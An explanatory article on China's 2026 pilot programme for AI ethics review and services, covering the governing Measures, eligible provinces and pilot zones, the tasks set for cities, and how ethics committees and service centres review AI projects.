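# China's 2026 pilot of AI ethics review and services

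## What the pilot is and the rules behind it

China's pilot of AI ethics review and services (人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划) is a government programme that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced in May 2026 and scheduled for 1 June to 30 November of that year. It aims to put a written requirement into regular practice. Before a university, company, hospital or institute begins certain AI projects, a panel must examine them for ethical risks. MIIT and nine other government bodies had set out this requirement earlier that spring in the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (the 2026 Measures).

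The pilot starts only in the provincial-level regions that contain a national pilot zone for AI, according to *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the English report of the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua. The official reason for the pilot, Xinhua reported, was that ethical risks, "including algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence", had become more prominent.

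Algorithmic discrimination, in which a system treats some people unfairly because of who they are or how they behave, is the older of the two concerns. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules by 解, 任 and 周, explains that a regulation on recommendation algorithms has, since March 2022, barred companies from using shoppers' tastes and buying habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Emotional dependence is a user's reliance on a chatbot or digital companion, much as people rely on one another. It was a late addition to the official account of the Measures. The examples in MIIT's own April commentary, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), were discrimination and deepfakes.

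The Measures explicitly require reviewers to ask about bias and discrimination but do not mention emotional dependence, a newer worry (full text reprinted by the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in *清风物语*, 2026). A committee that wants to raise emotional dependence has to do so under a broader heading such as human well-being, unless the project is one of the human-machine systems with strong effects on emotion that MIIT counts as high-risk.

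### Where the pilot runs

A national AI pilot zone is an area that MIIT has designated for trying out AI innovation and its use in industry. The zones began as industrial policy, before the ethics rules existed. Shanghai's Pudong New Area became the first in May 2019. *Jinan-Qingdao and Shenzhen to Build AI Application Pilot Zone after Shanghai* (Zhou, 2019) lists its three goals: a core cluster of AI companies, wider application of the technology, and a support system for innovation. Shenzhen and Jinan-Qingdao followed that autumn. In February 2021, MIIT added Beijing, Tianjin's Binhai New Area, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Chengdu, bringing the total to eight, as Xinhua reported at the time.

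Those eight zones are in seven provincial-level regions: Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Guangdong, Shandong, Sichuan and Zhejiang. The pilot also covers the province of any zone MIIT has designated since then. Because the pilot follows provincial borders, a province can nominate a city outside the zone.

Where the ethics pilot runs depends only on MIIT's AI pilot zones. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs a separate series of AI pilot zones with an almost identical English title. It had 11 by March 2020, according to *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hefei, Chongqing and Xi'an were on the science ministry's list but not among MIIT's eight. Shanghai has a zone of each kind, as Fudan University notes.

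### Ethics review, from medicine to AI

In an ethics review, a panel examines the plan for a research or development project before the work starts. It considers what harm the project could cause and whether the likely benefit justifies the risk, then approves the project, requires changes, or refuses it. Under the 2026 Measures, the panel is normally an ethics committee inside the organisation that runs the project, but an outside service centre can take the committee's place. Approved projects come back for periodic checks.

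Suppose a company wants to build a system that ranks job applicants. Nobody has trained a model yet, so the committee has nothing to test. It works from documents that describe where the training data will come from, how the developers chose it, what they will do about bias, whether a person can step in and overrule the system, and what happens if it goes wrong. The review is therefore different in kind from a safety test on a finished product, and its result depends heavily on what the applicant writes and whether the committee can read it critically.

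Ethics review comes from medical research, where the people at risk, such as those taking a trial drug or giving a blood sample, are known and present and can give consent. China's general rules for all fields of science, the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review of 2023 (the 2023 Measures), still reflect that origin. They require reviewers to check consent forms, the source of biological samples, compensation for injured participants and the treatment of laboratory animals, according to CSET's English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Most of these checks are no use for the job-ranking system, because the people it might harm will apply for work in two years' time and no one can identify them now to ask for their consent.

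Article 2 of the 2023 Measures brings AI work under ethics review in two ways. It counts research as research on humans if it uses personal information or data, which covers a good deal of AI work. It also covers activities that "do not directly involve human beings or laboratory animals" but may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. A further clause lists fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability as criteria for reviewing algorithms.

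Medical ethics committees protect patients, but Chinese AI ethics committees also have to consider effects on society as the state understands them. According to the summary in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation of the 2025 draft of the AI rules, committees are to confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". That phrase is CSET's reading. The draft itself uses the vaguer term "public order", alongside human dignity and health.

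AI ethics review took its method from medicine and has inherited the same difficulties. Liu Junrong, who heads a humanities institute at Guangzhou Medical University, told 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that the ability of institutions' ethics committees varies widely, and that no committee's members know every new biomedical field. If hospitals struggle to staff a panel for brain-computer interfaces, a software company setting up its first committee will probably struggle too.

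### From the 2022 Opinions to the pilot

Chinese authorities began with advice in September 2021, when a national expert committee on AI governance published ethical norms with six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) says the norms were meant to give "ethical guidance" (伦理指引) to people and organisations working on AI.

The pilot's institutional design dates from March 2022, when the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy document that outlined most of what the pilot is now testing. *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (CSET translation, 2025) calls for ethics committees in the life sciences, medicine and AI, specialised and regional review centres, a list of high-risk activities, and outside experts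 to check the reviews of high-risk projects. The document sets policy and leaves procedure to others. CSET's translator notes that the 2021 draft was titled "Guiding Opinions", which carries more authority in the Chinese system than plain "Opinions".

The 2023 Measures introduced procedural rules for ethics review. Ten bodies issued them, including the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was listed first, MIIT, and the Central Military Commission's science and technology committee. Jiang (2023) reported in *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* that the Measures were an attempt to deal with unclear responsibilities and non-standard procedures. They set out who sits on a committee, how it votes and when a project needs a second review. The rules covered AI projects from the start, so ethics review of AI in China predates the 2026 Measures.

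A version for AI alone took longer. MIIT and other departments opened a draft to public comment from 7 August to 22 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened consultation* (2025). The draft already provided for the committees, the service centres and the second review by experts, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* (2026). The final text removed respect for intellectual property and stronger accountability from the list of principles and added the protection of privacy and security. Accountability still appears later in the text, among the points that reviewers must examine.

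The final 2026 Measures adapt the general rules to AI. According to MIIT's commentary, they adjust the scope, the application papers, the points reviewers concentrate on, and the conditions for a simplified review. The 2023 Measures still apply to anything the 2026 Measures don't cover, so a committee needs both documents. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an industry and information technology expert, who fairly accurately calls the new text an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing framework.

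The larger novelty is the word "services" in the title. A whole chapter commits the government to supporting standards, training, risk-monitoring tools and help for small companies. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), an English translation with commentary, calls this pairing of control with assistance the system's most distinctive feature. In spring 2026, services were also the least developed part of the system, because the chapter encouraged them but did not set up any service centres. The pilot followed within weeks.

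Published accounts disagree about when the 2026 Measures were issued. The ten bodies issued them on 20 March, which is the date in the text reprinted by the Institute of Physics and the adoption date in Digital Policy Alert (2026). They were published about two weeks later, on 2 April according to b2fxxx's *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026), a personal blog with a machine translation of the notice. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) is dated 3 April, and Geopolitechs treats that day as the date of issue. The date matters legally because the Measures took effect on the day of issue. If the blog's date is right, they were in force for 13 days before the public could read them.

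Sources usually date the pilot to 9 May, including *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched pilot programme for ethics review* (2026). In Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the same day, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动*, 周 (2026) wrote only that MIIT had issued the notice "recently" (日前), so the ministry may have signed it slightly earlier.

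### Who is in charge

Article 29 of the 2026 Measures divides responsibility between two ministries. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates the supervision of ethics across all of science. It also provides the secretariat of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, which the 2022 Opinions place at the head of the whole system. MIIT, the ministry for manufacturing, telecoms and software, leads on AI ethics, together with other departments. It has the power to interpret the 2026 Measures, and the pilot is its project. The two ministries jointly draw up the re-examination list of AI projects that need a second review by outside experts.

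Each central department handles day-to-day supervision in its own sector, and each provincial-level government does so in its own territory. In the 2026 Measures, "localities" (地方) means the provincial department that the provincial government has put in charge of AI ethics. The pilot therefore begins with provinces, even though cities carry it out.

The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, runs a separate process called filing. Providers of recommendation algorithms and of deep synthesis (the generation of text, voices, images and virtual people) must register their algorithms if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. 解 and colleagues date these duties to March 2022 and January 2023. Ethics review applies to projects, so it can cover research that never becomes a public service and therefore never needs filing.

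Article 26 links the tracks by letting a project skip the second review by experts where filing, registration or licensing already makes ethical compliance a condition. The exemption does not cover the first review. MIIT presents it as a way to lighten the burden on companies. Geopolitechs describes a system in which companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the 2026 Measures contain no such clause.

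### What binds developers, and what the pilot adds

News reports tend to conflate the Measures with the pilot. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026), for instance, describes a six-month programme "requiring companies and research institutions to conduct ethics reviews". On that reading, developers outside the pilot regions would not have to conduct reviews, and those inside would no longer have to from 1 December.

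The requirement for ethics review comes from the 2026 Measures, not the pilot. The Measures have no end date and apply to AI research and development anywhere in mainland China that may raise the kinds of ethical risk they list. The pilot assigns tasks to governments. Provinces refine their rules and nominate cities, and the cities help to build committees and service centres and put them to use. Article 34 of the Measures already allowed provinces to write their own detailed rules, and the pilot gives some provinces a deadline for doing so.

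In English, Xinhua called the Measures a "trial guideline" and Yao called them a "pilot guideline", which adds to the confusion with the pilot programme and makes the Measures sound optional. Chinese authorities label rules "trial" (试行) when they expect to revise them, but the rules are binding in the meantime. The Measures use "shall" (应) throughout and provide for violations to be penalised under existing laws.

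周's report is closer to right in saying that the pilot is meant to put the Measures into practice first in some cities. A company in Hangzhou and one in a province without a zone have the same duty. The company in the province without a zone may have more trouble finding anyone to carry out the review, because Article 11 permits provinces to set up service centres but does not require them to.

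## What provinces and cities had to do from June to November 2026

MIIT's May 2026 notice is a work plan for governments. According to SESEC, the pilot was to produce professional reviewing bodies, more than five technical standards, a database of ethics-risk cases, and a set of technical tools and model applications. MIIT divided the work into four tasks: local rules, reviewing bodies, actual reviews, and a network for passing on information about risks. Provinces and cities share these tasks, and some tasks can't start until others are finished.

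### The timetable

Each province had to nominate one or two pilot cities and send MIIT an implementation plan by 20 May. Xinhua reported the notice on 9 May, so a province that first heard of the pilot that day had eleven days to pick a city, get its departments to agree and write the plan. The 2026 Measures had been public since early April, and a province that had already started writing its own detailed rules would have had something concrete to send, while the others could probably do little more than list intentions.

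The work ran from 1 June to 30 November. Six months is a reasonable time to write local rules or appoint a committee, but some tasks could start only after others were finished. A company needs a committee, or access to a service centre, before anyone can review its project. A high-risk project has to pass that first review before outside experts can re-examine it, and nobody can base a standard on review practice until some reviews have taken place. A city that spent the summer setting up committees would have had only the autumn for everything else.

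MIIT checks progress every month. SESEC reports that the ministry tracks ethics reviews and expert re-examinations, coordinates the sharing of risk information and sorts out practical problems. Monthly checks matter in so short a programme because a province that still had no project to re-examine in September could be alerted in time to find one. After 30 November each city submits a closing report for evaluation.

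### Eligible regions and chosen cities

In 2021, MIIT had eight AI pilot zones in seven provincial-level regions. Nanjing, the capital of Jiangsu, has had one since 2022, which brings the number of regions to at least eight. Nanjing's city government (2022) published its plan for the zone, *南京国家人工智能创新应用先导区建设实施方案*, that December.

| Provincial-level region | National AI pilot zone | In place since |
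|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Pudong New Area | 2019 |
| Guangdong | Shenzhen; Guangzhou | 2019; 2021 |
| Shandong | Jinan-Qingdao | 2019 |
| Beijing | Beijing | 2021 |
| Tianjin | Binhai New Area | 2021 |
| Zhejiang | Hangzhou | 2021 |
| Sichuan | Chengdu | 2021 |
| Jiangsu | Nanjing | 2022 |

These eight regions could each nominate one or two cities, for a total of eight to sixteen. Guangdong has two zones and could nominate Shenzhen and Guangzhou, but then no other city in the province could take part. Shandong has one zone, which covers two cities, Jinan and Qingdao. Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin are cities with the rank of a province, so a system in which provinces nominate cities doesn't fit them well. The municipal government either does the work of both province and city or gives the city's part to a district.

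MIIT has been vague about which cities it chose for the pilot. At a government press conference on 26 August, the ministry said it was organising ethics review and services in "several cities" (多个城市), as 姜 (2026) reported for the Beijing News in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*. A developer in Suzhou, which is in Jiangsu but outside the Nanjing zone, could not tell from that statement whether Suzhou was included.

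Nanjing's plan illustrates what a zone was for before ethics became part of its work. The city aimed to have five AI industrial parks, 100 leading AI companies and more than 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) in revenue from its core AI industry by 2025. It also promised an "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) approach to AI policy and a contest for companies to solve technical problems set by the city.

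Starting ethics review in these zones makes sense because they have projects to review. The drawback is that a city government with a revenue target for AI companies must now also ensure that someone reviews those companies' projects and occasionally delays one. A city could do both properly, but if a promising company complains about a slow review, city officials have a reason to take its side.

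### Local rules, and a department to lead

For the first task, provinces refine their rules for AI ethics review, and cities improve how their departments work together on ethics. So by the end of the pilot, provinces should have rules that a committee can follow, and each pilot city should have settled which department deals with what.

Cities need such an arrangement because different departments oversee different AI projects. Health authorities oversee a hospital's diagnostic system and education authorities a university laboratory's model, while a software company deals mostly with the industry department. Science departments have usually handled research ethics. The national government has the same division between the science ministry and MIIT, so MIIT's pilot reaches cities where another department may already be in charge of ethics.

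In Shenzhen, for example, the city government's 2024 plan for science ethics, *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案*, set up a coordination mechanism that directs ethics governance across the city and decides major cases. The mechanism's office is in the city's science and technology innovation bureau. A panel of experts advises on important decisions, and each member department supervises reviews and investigates cases within its remit. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission and a similar mechanism for Guangdong province guide and supervise the Shenzhen mechanism's work.

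If Guangdong nominated Shenzhen, the city could assign the AI pilot to the existing mechanism or to its industry department. Under the existing mechanism, the science bureau would run a project for which MIIT wants monthly results. The industry department knows the companies better, but putting it in charge would create a second chain of command. The existing mechanism looks like the better choice, because a company with a medical AI product would otherwise have to find out which of two offices it answers to.

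Beijing's draft measures on science ethics, *关于加强科技伦理治理的实施办法*, also call for city-level coordination and closer links between the departments that oversee each industry. The draft gives scientific societies a larger role and proposes to explore ways for the public to take part in ethics governance. It is based partly on the national measures for ethics review in life science and medical research, so hospitals and their committees are considered from the start. Shenzhen's plan is based on the general national rules and Guangdong's provincial plan. Beijing has no province above it, so it has to write the provincial-level rules itself.

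Both documents are older than the pilot and cover every field of science. They show that Shenzhen, a city with a zone, already had an office, a panel of experts and a division of labour to build on. A pilot city without these would have had to create them while its first reviews were under way.

### Committees and service centres

For the second task, governments are to "guide" (指导) the building of ethics committees and "explore" (探索) the building of service centres, in the notice's wording as 周 reported it. "Guide" fits the legal position, because universities, institutes and companies set up their own committees, and a city can advise and press them but can't do it for them. Chinese ministries write "explore" when they want something tried but don't yet want to promise it. Read strictly, the wording means that a city that studied the matter and decided against a centre would have done what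 MIIT asked.

The third task makes it hard in practice for a city to only explore the idea of a service centre. According to SESEC, the pilot directs organisations without their own committee to the local centre, so a city with many small AI companies would have nowhere to send them if it hadn't set one up. SESEC also says that the pilot "will establish" professional institutions. A city that wanted to do well had to open a centre, or at least arrange for an existing body to act as one.

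Cities could still decide where to put most of their effort. A city with a few large companies and universities gains most from good committees inside them, since those committees will review most of the projects. A shared centre makes more sense where most developers are small, because a company of thirty people can't easily spare staff to review its own work or find an outside expert to join them. SESEC writes that committees and centres are meant to give "independent oversight", but that describes a centre better than a committee, which belongs to the organisation whose projects it reviews.

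More than two months into the pilot, even the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research arm of MIIT, was still preparing a service centre. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported on 20 August that CAICT's Technology Ethics Research Center planned to speed up work on the centre in the second half of the year. It would conduct AI ethics reviews and advise companies. CAICT has specialists in the subject and close ties to the ministry that wrote the rules. If CAICT needed the second half of 2026 to get a centre ready, opening one by November would have been a good result for a city that began in June with neither advantage.

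### Reviewing real projects

The third task required cities to have reviewers examine actual AI projects, using existing guidelines on assessing AI's ethical risks and on the ethics of generative AI as reference standards. Cities therefore didn't have to develop a method first, and their results should be easier to compare. MLex described the reviews as running "across key industries", but neither Xinhua nor SESEC lists any, so each city presumably chooses projects from its local industries.

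A city that picks simple projects will finish more reviews but learn little from them. A difficult project, such as a companion chatbot for lonely people, will show whether the city's committees can judge a risk that the guidelines describe only in general terms.

For high-risk projects, provincial authorities had to write a procedure for expert re-examination and carry out at least three re-examinations during the pilot. This minimum is the firmest number in the plan. If it applies to each province separately, as SESEC's wording suggests, the eight regions would carry out at least 24 in total.

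A province could have had trouble reaching even the low target of three. It first needed three high-risk projects, each with a plan written by the applicant and approved by a committee. In a province whose committees were new in June, the first suitable project might not have been approved until the autumn. Shanghai or Guangdong, with many AI companies, should have found the target easier to reach than most.

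SESEC reports that provinces use what they learn from these cases to update the re-examination list. A province might find that one category is so broad that it includes harmless projects, or that no category covers a risky kind of project. Twenty-four cases are enough to reveal such faults, but too few to show how common a risk is. They are also less useful if they are similar, because a province whose cases all involved companion chatbots would have nothing to report about the rest of the list.

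The same task also covers standards. Cities bring together companies and other developers to help draft and test standards on risk assessment and on setting up a committee, and they try out certification for organisations' AI ethics management systems. GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has launched the Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an English version of a Securities Times report, likewise mentions both drafting and "verification". So MIIT wanted somebody to use the draft standards on real projects within the six months. The developers who help write the standards know what a committee can realistically check, but they also have an interest in keeping the list of checks short because they will have to follow the standards themselves.

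### A three-tier network

The fourth task is to link central government, provinces and cities in what MIIT calls an "agile governance" (敏捷治理) network. This stock phrase in Chinese technology policy means that regulators watch a technology closely and adjust their rules as it changes, rather than waiting for a new law. Shenzhen's plan and Beijing's draft both use the phrase.

GMT8 Press lists three parts: notification of review results, reporting of information about ethical risks, and warnings. For example, a committee in one city could review a companion chatbot and approve it with conditions, and the city would pass the result on. If a follow-up check some months later found that many users had stopped seeing their friends, the city would report this to the province, and the province would report it to MIIT. The ministry would then warn the other pilot cities, where committees may be reviewing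 similar products.

Such a network could help most with risks that no single committee can recognise. A committee can't tell whether a few worrying signs in one product are a coincidence, but a ministry can be more confident that they aren't if four cities report them. This depends on cities passing on bad news, which they may hesitate to do because it could embarrass a local company or suggest that a local committee approved something it should have stopped.

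All three levels of government have to act, and each of the three channels should work by 30 November. Cities have some choice over who collects the information and how they get it from companies. Deciding which risks are worth reporting is harder. If the threshold is low, the province receives many trivial notices, and if it is high, the province learns of a problem only after people have been harmed. Neither SESEC nor GMT8 Press mentions a common threshold. If each city set its own, four reports from one city might describe the same amount of risk as one report from another.

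In Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, the network has one fewer level, unless a district takes the city's place. Information there goes through fewer steps, so fewer people might question it.

### The monitoring network and the "ethics classes"

MIIT also planned a national service network for monitoring AI ethics risks (全国人工智能科技伦理风险监测服务网络). It is separate from the three-tier network, which connects governments so that they can report to one another. The monitoring network is meant to help the pilot cities by giving them what 周 calls "intellectual support" (智力支撑), which in practice means expertise.

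That help consists of training materials, regular "ethics classes" (伦理课堂), and monitoring with early warnings. The classes may be the most useful, because the pilot needs many reviewers quickly and hardly anyone has done this work before. An engineer who joins a committee can follow how a model works but may never have had to decide whether a benefit justifies a risk to someone else. A lawyer or doctor is more likely to have made such decisions but to have trouble following the model. With shared materials, reviewers would at least have the same questions to ask, so a committee in Chengdu would be less likely to refuse what one in Hangzhou approves.

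A class can teach the procedure in a few days, but judgement takes longer and comes mostly from cases. The planned database of ethics-risk cases could help by letting a new committee look up how others had dealt with a similar project. Cities would have to contribute cases in enough detail to be useful, and companies may object if the details reveal an unreleased product.

Monitoring could catch projects that ethics committees never see because their developers didn't apply for review. A monitoring service could notice a problem in a product already on the market and trace it back to a project that should have been reviewed. Its warning would then be useful to the city as well as to the committee, since the city could ask the developer why nobody had reviewed the project.

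### Rewards for doing well

According to SESEC, regions that do well receive official recognition, publicity at major events, and preference in policy and funding. This preference is likely to matter most to a city trying to build up its AI industry, since it could bring money to the companies that the reviews delay. SESEC mentions no penalty for regions that do badly.

This gives provinces a reason to take part seriously. It also gives them a reason to increase the reviews and re-examinations that MIIT tracks each month. A city can raise its number of reviews by sending easy projects to its committees. A refusal or a long argument over a difficult project adds no more to the total than a quick approval, and it uses up more time and goodwill.

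MIIT could correct for this by reading some of the case files and giving credit for hard cases, including those in which a committee refused approval. The closing reports are less reliable, because each city writes its own and could gain a reward from it.

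## Which projects need review, and who reviews them

Before a review can start, the developer has to decide whether the project falls under the 2026 Measures and, if so, who should review it, because no official decides this in advance. Article 12 requires the person in charge of a covered project to apply for review, so reviewers won't learn of a project if that person sees no ethical risk in it.

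### What Article 2 covers

The 2026 Measures apply to AI research, technology development and similar activities in mainland China that may create ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They also apply to any other project that requires an AI ethics review under a law, administrative regulation or national rule. The 2025 draft, in CSET's translation, had nearly the same list but began with "human health". The final text moves dignity to the front and widens "human health" to "life and health".

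The word "may" (可能) sets a low bar, because a project can count even if its developer doesn't expect harm. Article 19 offers a simplified review to projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, so even these projects must be within the scope of the Measures. To treat a project as outside the scope, the developer has to be able to say that there is no plausible risk in any of the five areas.

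The 2026 Measures don't explain how to reach that judgement, so the 2023 Measures apply. Under their Article 9, in CSET's translation, anyone starting a scientific or technical project first assesses its ethical risks, using a method written by the organisation's ethics committee. If the assessment puts the project within the scope, the project leader applies for review. This works well enough in a university with an established committee, but a start-up without one has no method of its own, so its engineers have less help with the first and most important judgement.

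The five areas are vague, which makes that judgement harder. *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (刘, 2026) reports a complaint by the scholar Jiang Xiaojuan at the founding of China's first national academic society for science and technology ethics in November 2026. Jiang said that ethical demands are hard to carry out because they come with principles but no concrete standards. Jiang was speaking of the whole field, but Article 2 is a good example. It defines neither dignity nor sustainable development, so sensible engineers could disagree about whether a product concerns either.

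Local rules can cover more than the national text. A guide from Chongqing's science and technology bureau (2024), *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, has a separate category for the management, development, supply and use of AI. A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic system and only uses it is probably outside the 2026 Measures, which are mainly about research and development, but in Chongqing it would have reason to ask whether it needs a review.

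### Three cases

Whether a defect detector needs ethics review depends on what it inspects and whom it monitors. Suppose a factory trains a model on photographs of phone casings to find scratches. The photographs show no people, and the worst result of an error is that a customer gets a scratched phone or the factory scraps a good one, so the project needs no review. If the factory makes brake discs instead, a missed crack could kill someone, and the project comes under life and health. If the cameras also film the workers and the factory uses the results to compare them, the company is building a tool for monitoring staff, which raises a question of dignity. Under Article 15, reviewers are to look for "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), a term that Geopolitechs connects with the treatment of delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers.

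The model that ranks job applicants seems clearly to need review, although Article 2 doesn't mention discrimination or fairness. A developer could cite that omission to argue against review, but the argument would be weak. Article 15 requires reviewers to check for bias and for fair access to opportunities, which would have little purpose if systems that distribute opportunities were outside the scope. Unfair treatment because of sex or birthplace is also a clear enough injury to dignity. The China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under MIIT, lists discrimination among five main types of AI ethics risk in *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025).

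The 2023 Measures require a review anyway if the company trains the model on past applicants' CVs, because doing so uses personal information. An employer that licenses the finished product is in a different position because it develops nothing. But if the employer retrains the product on its own hiring records, it has started a development project and has to check whether Article 2 covers that project.

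Whether work on a foreign company's model falls under the Measures depends on where the work happens. Article 2 covers activities "within the territory" (境内), and CSET's translator notes that the term excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. If a company trains a model in California, the training is outside the Measures, even if people in China later use the model. The company may still have to comply with the internet regulator's filing rules if it offers the model to the Chinese public. If a laboratory in Shanghai then adapts the model to advise patients, that adaptation is development in China, and the laboratory needs a review. A foreign company's research centre in Beijing is subject to the same rules as a Chinese company there.

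Article 2 is less clear about projects carried out partly abroad, because it doesn't specify which part of the work determines whether a project is within the scope. If a team of engineers in Hangzhou rents computers in Singapore to train its model, the project is probably within the scope, because the design, the choice of data and the testing all take place in Hangzhou.

### Must every AI developer have a committee?

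Geopolitechs writes that the 2026 Measures require all universities, research institutions and companies engaged in AI development to establish ethics committees. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* also describes internal committees as a requirement, with service centres as the alternative for organisations that lack the capacity.

Article 9 makes organisations that carry out AI activities responsible for managing their own ethics reviews, but it does not require all of them to have an AI ethics committee, though it can read that way in translation. Under the article, they "shall" set one up "in accordance with the relevant requirements of Article 4" of the 2023 Measures. Article 4 requires a committee at organisations in life sciences, medicine, AI and similar fields whose research touches ethically sensitive areas. Other organisations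 that need ethics reviews may set one up, depending on their circumstances. The Chinese text of Article 4, in a copy of the Measures on South China Normal University's website, uses 应 ("shall") for the first group and 可 ("may") for the second.

The strict reading makes Article 9's reference to Article 4 almost redundant. Its defenders can say that the reference covers only how to set up a committee, and that the duty to set one up falls on everyone. But all Article 4 requires on that point is staff, office space, money and independence, and Article 9 repeats all of these in its next sentence. Article 12 also counts against the strict reading, because it explains where to apply if an organisation has no committee, and treats this as an ordinary situation. MIIT's commentary similarly says that a project leader applies to the committee or to a service centre.

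So the conditional reading is better. Under that reading, an AI developer must have a committee if its research touches an ethically sensitive area, and otherwise it may choose whether to have one. The maker of the scratch detector has no such duty under either reading, because the Measures don't apply to its project.

The 2023 Measures don't define "ethically sensitive." 顾, 尤, 郑 and colleagues (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, raised this problem in *企业或需自设伦理委员会* as soon as the Measures came out. In their reading, companies with sensitive research and a substantial need for review had to form a committee, while others could decide whether to form one and might commission outside reviews. They added that fields such as AI are so broad that companies needed regulators to draw a clearer line.

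Article 4 makes a committee compulsory only for organisations that work in a field such as AI and whose research touches a sensitive area. The second condition would be pointless if all AI work counted as sensitive. Not every project that needs review can be sensitive either, because Article 4 lets "other" organisations that need reviews choose whether to set up a committee. Some projects must therefore be risky enough to need a review but not a compulsory committee.

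A company developing anything on the re-examination list should assume that it needs a committee. The hiring model doesn't obviously belong on the list, but it affects people's livelihoods, so a cautious company that regularly builds such models would set up a committee. Provinces could end the uncertainty by defining sensitive areas in the detailed rules they have been asked to write for the pilot.

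The final text also changed who must set up a committee. The 2025 draft required one of organisations "with the conditions" (有条件的单位), as the Xinmin Evening News (2025) quoted it in *人工智能时代的科技伦理*, so the duty depended on an organisation's means. A large company with harmless projects would have needed a committee, while a poor start-up with a dangerous project could have claimed it lacked the means. The final version bases the duty on the research instead, which is fairer to the public but harder on the start-up. The start-up can still send its project to a service centre under Article 12, but the Measures don't say whether this excuses it from forming its own committee.

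### Who sits on a committee

Under Article 7 of the 2023 Measures, a committee has at least seven members, including a chair and several deputy chairs. At least five members must attend a review meeting, a figure SESEC mistakenly gives as the committee's minimum size. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years. The committee must include men, women and people from outside the organisation, and in ethnic minority areas it must also include members who know local conditions.

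Article 10 of the 2026 Measures adds the expertise needed for AI: the technology, its applications, ethics and law. The person who knows the application is easy to overlook. For the hiring model, this might be an experienced recruiter, who would know that a gap in a CV often means time off for a child or an illness. The engineers might treat the gap as a useful signal, and the lawyer might not notice that the model was using it.

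Article 8 of the 2023 Measures requires committee members to be able to review ethics and to have a clean record in research integrity. They must give their opinions independently, attend regular training, keep information confidential and step aside when they have a conflict of interest. Article 6 requires the committee to have a charter, with rules on conflicts of interest, confidentiality and files. Under Article 5, besides reviewing projects, the committee advises researchers on assessing risks, trains them, decides whether a project is on the re-examination list, and receives complaints and helps investigate them.

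The organisation has to provide staff, premises and money, and take "effective measures" to let the committee work independently. Neither set of Measures specifies what these are or fixes the number of outside members, so a company could fill nearly every seat with its own employees. An engineer on such a committee may have to vote against a project that the company's head has already announced. A company that took independence seriously would appoint several outsiders and not let its project leaders choose them.

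Hospitals and universities often already have an ethics committee. The 2026 Measures don't say whether that committee can review AI projects or whether the organisation needs a separate one. Adding AI specialists to the existing committee seems the sensible choice, as long as its membership meets Article 10. This would suit projects that raise both medical and technical questions, such as a diagnostic system.

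### Service centres

Under Article 11, provincial authorities and central government departments may set up service centres by building on existing organisations, such as universities or research institutes. A consultancy can sell ethics advice, but it can't become a service centre on its own initiative. A pilot city can't set one up entirely on its own authority either, because the Measures give that power to the department the province has put in charge.

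A centre can review projects, carry out expert re-examinations, train people and give advice when commissioned to do so. It must have written procedures and full-time staff able to do this work, whereas committee members usually have other jobs. It answers to the provincial authority or the central department concerned. The Measures don't specify how many staff a centre needs, and they allow it to use the rules for committees as a reference, so a small centre might rely on a handful of employees and a list of outside experts.

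A centre may not both review and re-examine the same project. The 2025 draft had no such rule, although its Article 23 already let authorities hand re-examinations to a service centre. A centre could therefore have approved a risky project and then upheld its own decision on re-examination. The final text added re-examination to the list of services and introduced the ban. The 2023 Measures already barred committee members from taking part in re-examinations of their own committee's cases, and the ban extends that rule to service centres.

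In a province with a single centre, the ban means that if the centre reviews a high-risk project, the province has to assemble the re-examination panel without it. If the province instead reserves the centre for re-examinations, small companies with high-risk projects have nowhere nearby to go for the first review.

The ban doesn't stop a centre from advising a company and then reviewing the same project. A company might pay a centre to help it write a risk assessment, and the centre's reviewers would then judge a document their colleagues helped write. Provinces could deal with this in their own rules, most simply by extending the ban to advice on a particular project while still allowing general training.

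Article 13 of the 2023 Measures allows an organisation without a suitable committee to commission another organisation's committee in writing. The 2026 Measures mention only service centres for this purpose, but they leave the general rules in force for whatever they don't cover. A small company in a province without a centre could therefore reasonably ask a university's committee to review its project, since it would otherwise have a duty it couldn't fulfil.

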